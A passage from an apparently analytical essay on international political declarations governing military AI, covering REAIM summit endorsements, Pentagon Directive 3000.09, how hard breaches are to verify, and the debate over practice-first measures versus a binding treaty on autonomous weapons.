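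The lists of endorsers support that explanation. Twenty-four of the 57 governments that endorsed the text in The Hague are missing from the A Coruña list. If detailed wording had driven countries away, those with the most ambitious weapons programmes should have left first. The United States did leave, but so did Mongolia, Montenegro and Zimbabwe, while Britain, France, South Korea and Türkiye stayed and Ukraine joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are also missing. All four recently left the mine ban because of Russia and may have grown wary of any limit on weapons, or they may not have wanted to sign a text that the United States had refused. Finland also left the mine ban but endorsed the A Coruña text.

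The document also fell short of what REAIM's expert advisory commission had recommended in September 2025. According to CIGI, the commission's recommendations included a permanent international dialogue on military AI and a bar on AI ever authorising a nuclear strike. The summit's text provides for neither. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that three of the commission's five core recommendations are missing, and describes another summit as doubtful.

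### What changed after governments signed

The clearest result of the American declaration is that officials met and exchanged information. In March 2024, more than 150 representatives of 60 countries spent two days near Washington discussing how to apply the declaration, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Of the 54 governments that had endorsed it, 46 took part, and 14 other governments sent observers. A Pentagon official demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects. The countries formed three working groups. Bahrain and the United States led the one on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal the one on training and documentation, and Austria the one on legal reviews and senior oversight.

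The meeting may well have helped some armies write better rules. But the evidence for its value comes mainly from the American officials who organised it, and Breaking Defense does not report that any country changed a policy or rejected a weapon as a result.

It is also hard to credit the declaration with much, because for the United States and its NATO allies it mostly repeated existing policy. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO adopted substantially similar ones in 2021, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal. Depp, who supports the declaration, warned that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior". Any real change would more likely be in countries outside that group, such as Bahrain, the Dominican Republic or Libya. That change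 would be worth having, but few of those countries are likely to decide how the world uses autonomous weapons.

The US policy behind the pledge is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, three weeks before the State Department presented the declaration. With some exceptions, the directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of the senior oversight the declaration calls for.

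The Pentagon has been under orders since June 2026 to rewrite the directive. Because the directive is an internal document, the Pentagon can change it without the approval of Congress or the other governments that endorsed the declaration. The declaration would also allow a much looser directive. It provides only that senior officials should oversee these systems "effectively and appropriately", so the Pentagon could merge the two reviews into one, or exempt many more weapons, and still claim to be following the declaration. The halt in nuclear testing had a firmer basis at first, because Congress had written it into law.

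Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) also describes a rapid shift in American diplomacy, from leadership in international forums under President Biden to a more isolationist position under President Trump. Horowitz and Kahn's article on the A Coruña summit refers to training and advice "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that REAIM take over some of it, which implies that the American effort had at least slowed. A declaration that depends on one sponsor to organise its meetings can lose most of its practical value if that sponsor stops, even if no state withdraws.

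### Breaches that nobody can see

Six of the declaration's ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Some flexibility is reasonable because the same text covers both missiles and payroll software, and Steene and Jenks argue that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm. But the government that wants a weapon also decides how much testing is appropriate for it.

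Even the more definite measures leave room for argument. Under one of them, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". In 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make its Claude models available for "all lawful uses", which sounds like the opposite. The Pentagon could answer that the measure applies to each system and not to the contract, and that it defines a use whenever it builds Claude into a system. The declaration doesn't give anyone the authority to settle the question.

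A few of the steps, such as carrying out a legal review of a weapon, are clear enough to check. The A Coruña document also encourages each country to appoint an official responsible for military AI, and outsiders could easily see whether a country had done so. Appointing an official resembles giving the missile launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, and is about as small a concession.

Outsiders would not detect most breaches. They can photograph the damage from an air strike, but the photographs do not show whether anyone tested the targeting software or trained the officer who relied on it. The declaration's provision on audits does not help them because, as Steene and Jenks make clear, only a country's own defence personnel need to be able to examine its systems. Under the A Coruña document, each country would likewise keep its own audit trails, with no duty to show them to others.

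Governments could agree to publish the same short form every year, stating how many new weapons systems they had reviewed and how many they had rejected or sent back. This would not reveal how the weapons work. It would be obvious if a government failed to publish the form, but false figures would be harder to spot.

Governments gain more from ignoring some of these measures than others. Armies do not want weapons that fail or hit their own troops, so they already have reasons to test software and train operators. In an invented example, a new targeting program has a 30 percent chance of a failure that would do 20 units of harm, and six months of tests would prevent that failure. The tests therefore prevent 6 units of expected harm (0.3 × 20). In peacetime the delay does the army 2 units of harm, so it runs the tests whether or not it has signed anything. In a war the delay might do 10 units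 of harm, and the army would skip the tests.

A requirement for human judgement is harder to obey, because waiting for a person can mean losing the target. Armies are increasingly tempted to ignore it as they come to depend on these systems. Pearson writes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that military AI has moved from experiments to operations and can now propose or carry out strikes within seconds. Armies are therefore most likely to follow the measures where they would have been careful anyway, and least likely to in wartime, when a mistake about a target kills people.

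### Are the most capable states the least willing?

Chesterman observes in passing that on autonomous weapons, states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments "tended to vary inversely with capacity to deploy such systems". He offers no data for this, but it fits fairly well with the talks in Geneva, where Russia and the United States resisted references to human control even in non-binding principles.

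It fits the measures on military AI poorly. The United States wrote one of them. China and the United States both endorsed the text in The Hague, and Türkiye and Ukraine, which make and use large numbers of drones, endorsed the one in A Coruña. In 2026, European diplomats named six countries as resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. All of them but Israel had endorsed the Hague text, and Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye had also endorsed the A Coruña text.

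In The Hague, the countries that want a treaty did nearly the opposite of what Chesterman's remark would suggest. Of the seven sponsors of the November 2026 proposal to negotiate, only Belgium is on the Dutch list of 2023, although Belgium, Austria, Ireland and Panama are all on the Spanish list. The lists do not show why a government stayed out. Some may not have sent a delegation, and others may not have wanted to support a non-binding alternative to a treaty.

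Capable states seem willing to endorse a text that requires little of them, and more reluctant when it requires more. The change of government better explains why the United States changed its position between Seoul and A Coruña, seventeen months later, than this pattern does. The United States could already deploy military AI at the time of Seoul, and the A Coruña document contained no demand that would obviously have been a heavy burden. India and Israel, which are on neither the Dutch nor the Spanish list, fit Chesterman's remark more closely than the United States does.

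### The case for starting with practice

Supporters of these measures would say this judges them by the wrong standard. Steene and Jenks call the declaration only a first step. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it was "not just a piece of paper" because it was meant to build countries' ability to meet the standards. Armies that test weapons differently, and mean different things by "testing", cannot easily agree on a limit. Mallory Stewart of the State Department valued the chance for governments to discuss their difficulties with one another in private, which they cannot do at a conference with many campaigners present.

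Horowitz and Kahn make a similar argument about diplomacy in general. They write that armies are adopting AI now and want to know how to use it safely, while the UN talks continue at a "glacial pace" and risk becoming disconnected from the technology. They suggest that middle powers keep REAIM going and use it to train and advise other countries, whatever China and the United States do. Chesterman also sees some merit in starting broadly, pointing out that human rights law developed partly because governments deliberately began with commitments that had many supporters and required little.

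Campaigners for a treaty replied that such a start would compete with the rules they wanted. In 2023 an official of Stop Killer Robots called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. The declaration has not obviously undermined those efforts. Austria led one of the declaration's working groups in 2024 and was among the seven sponsors of a binding protocol in 2026, and support for a treaty grew in the years between.

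A better test of the supporters' argument is whether the shared vocabulary helped governments negotiate. The Seoul document, which the United States endorsed under its previous president, includes the need for military AI to be reliable and for personnel to be able to trace and explain its outputs. The A Coruña document repeats both points. Yet in September 2026 the expert group's text lost its references to reliability and traceability, even though dozens of governments had already accepted these words elsewhere.
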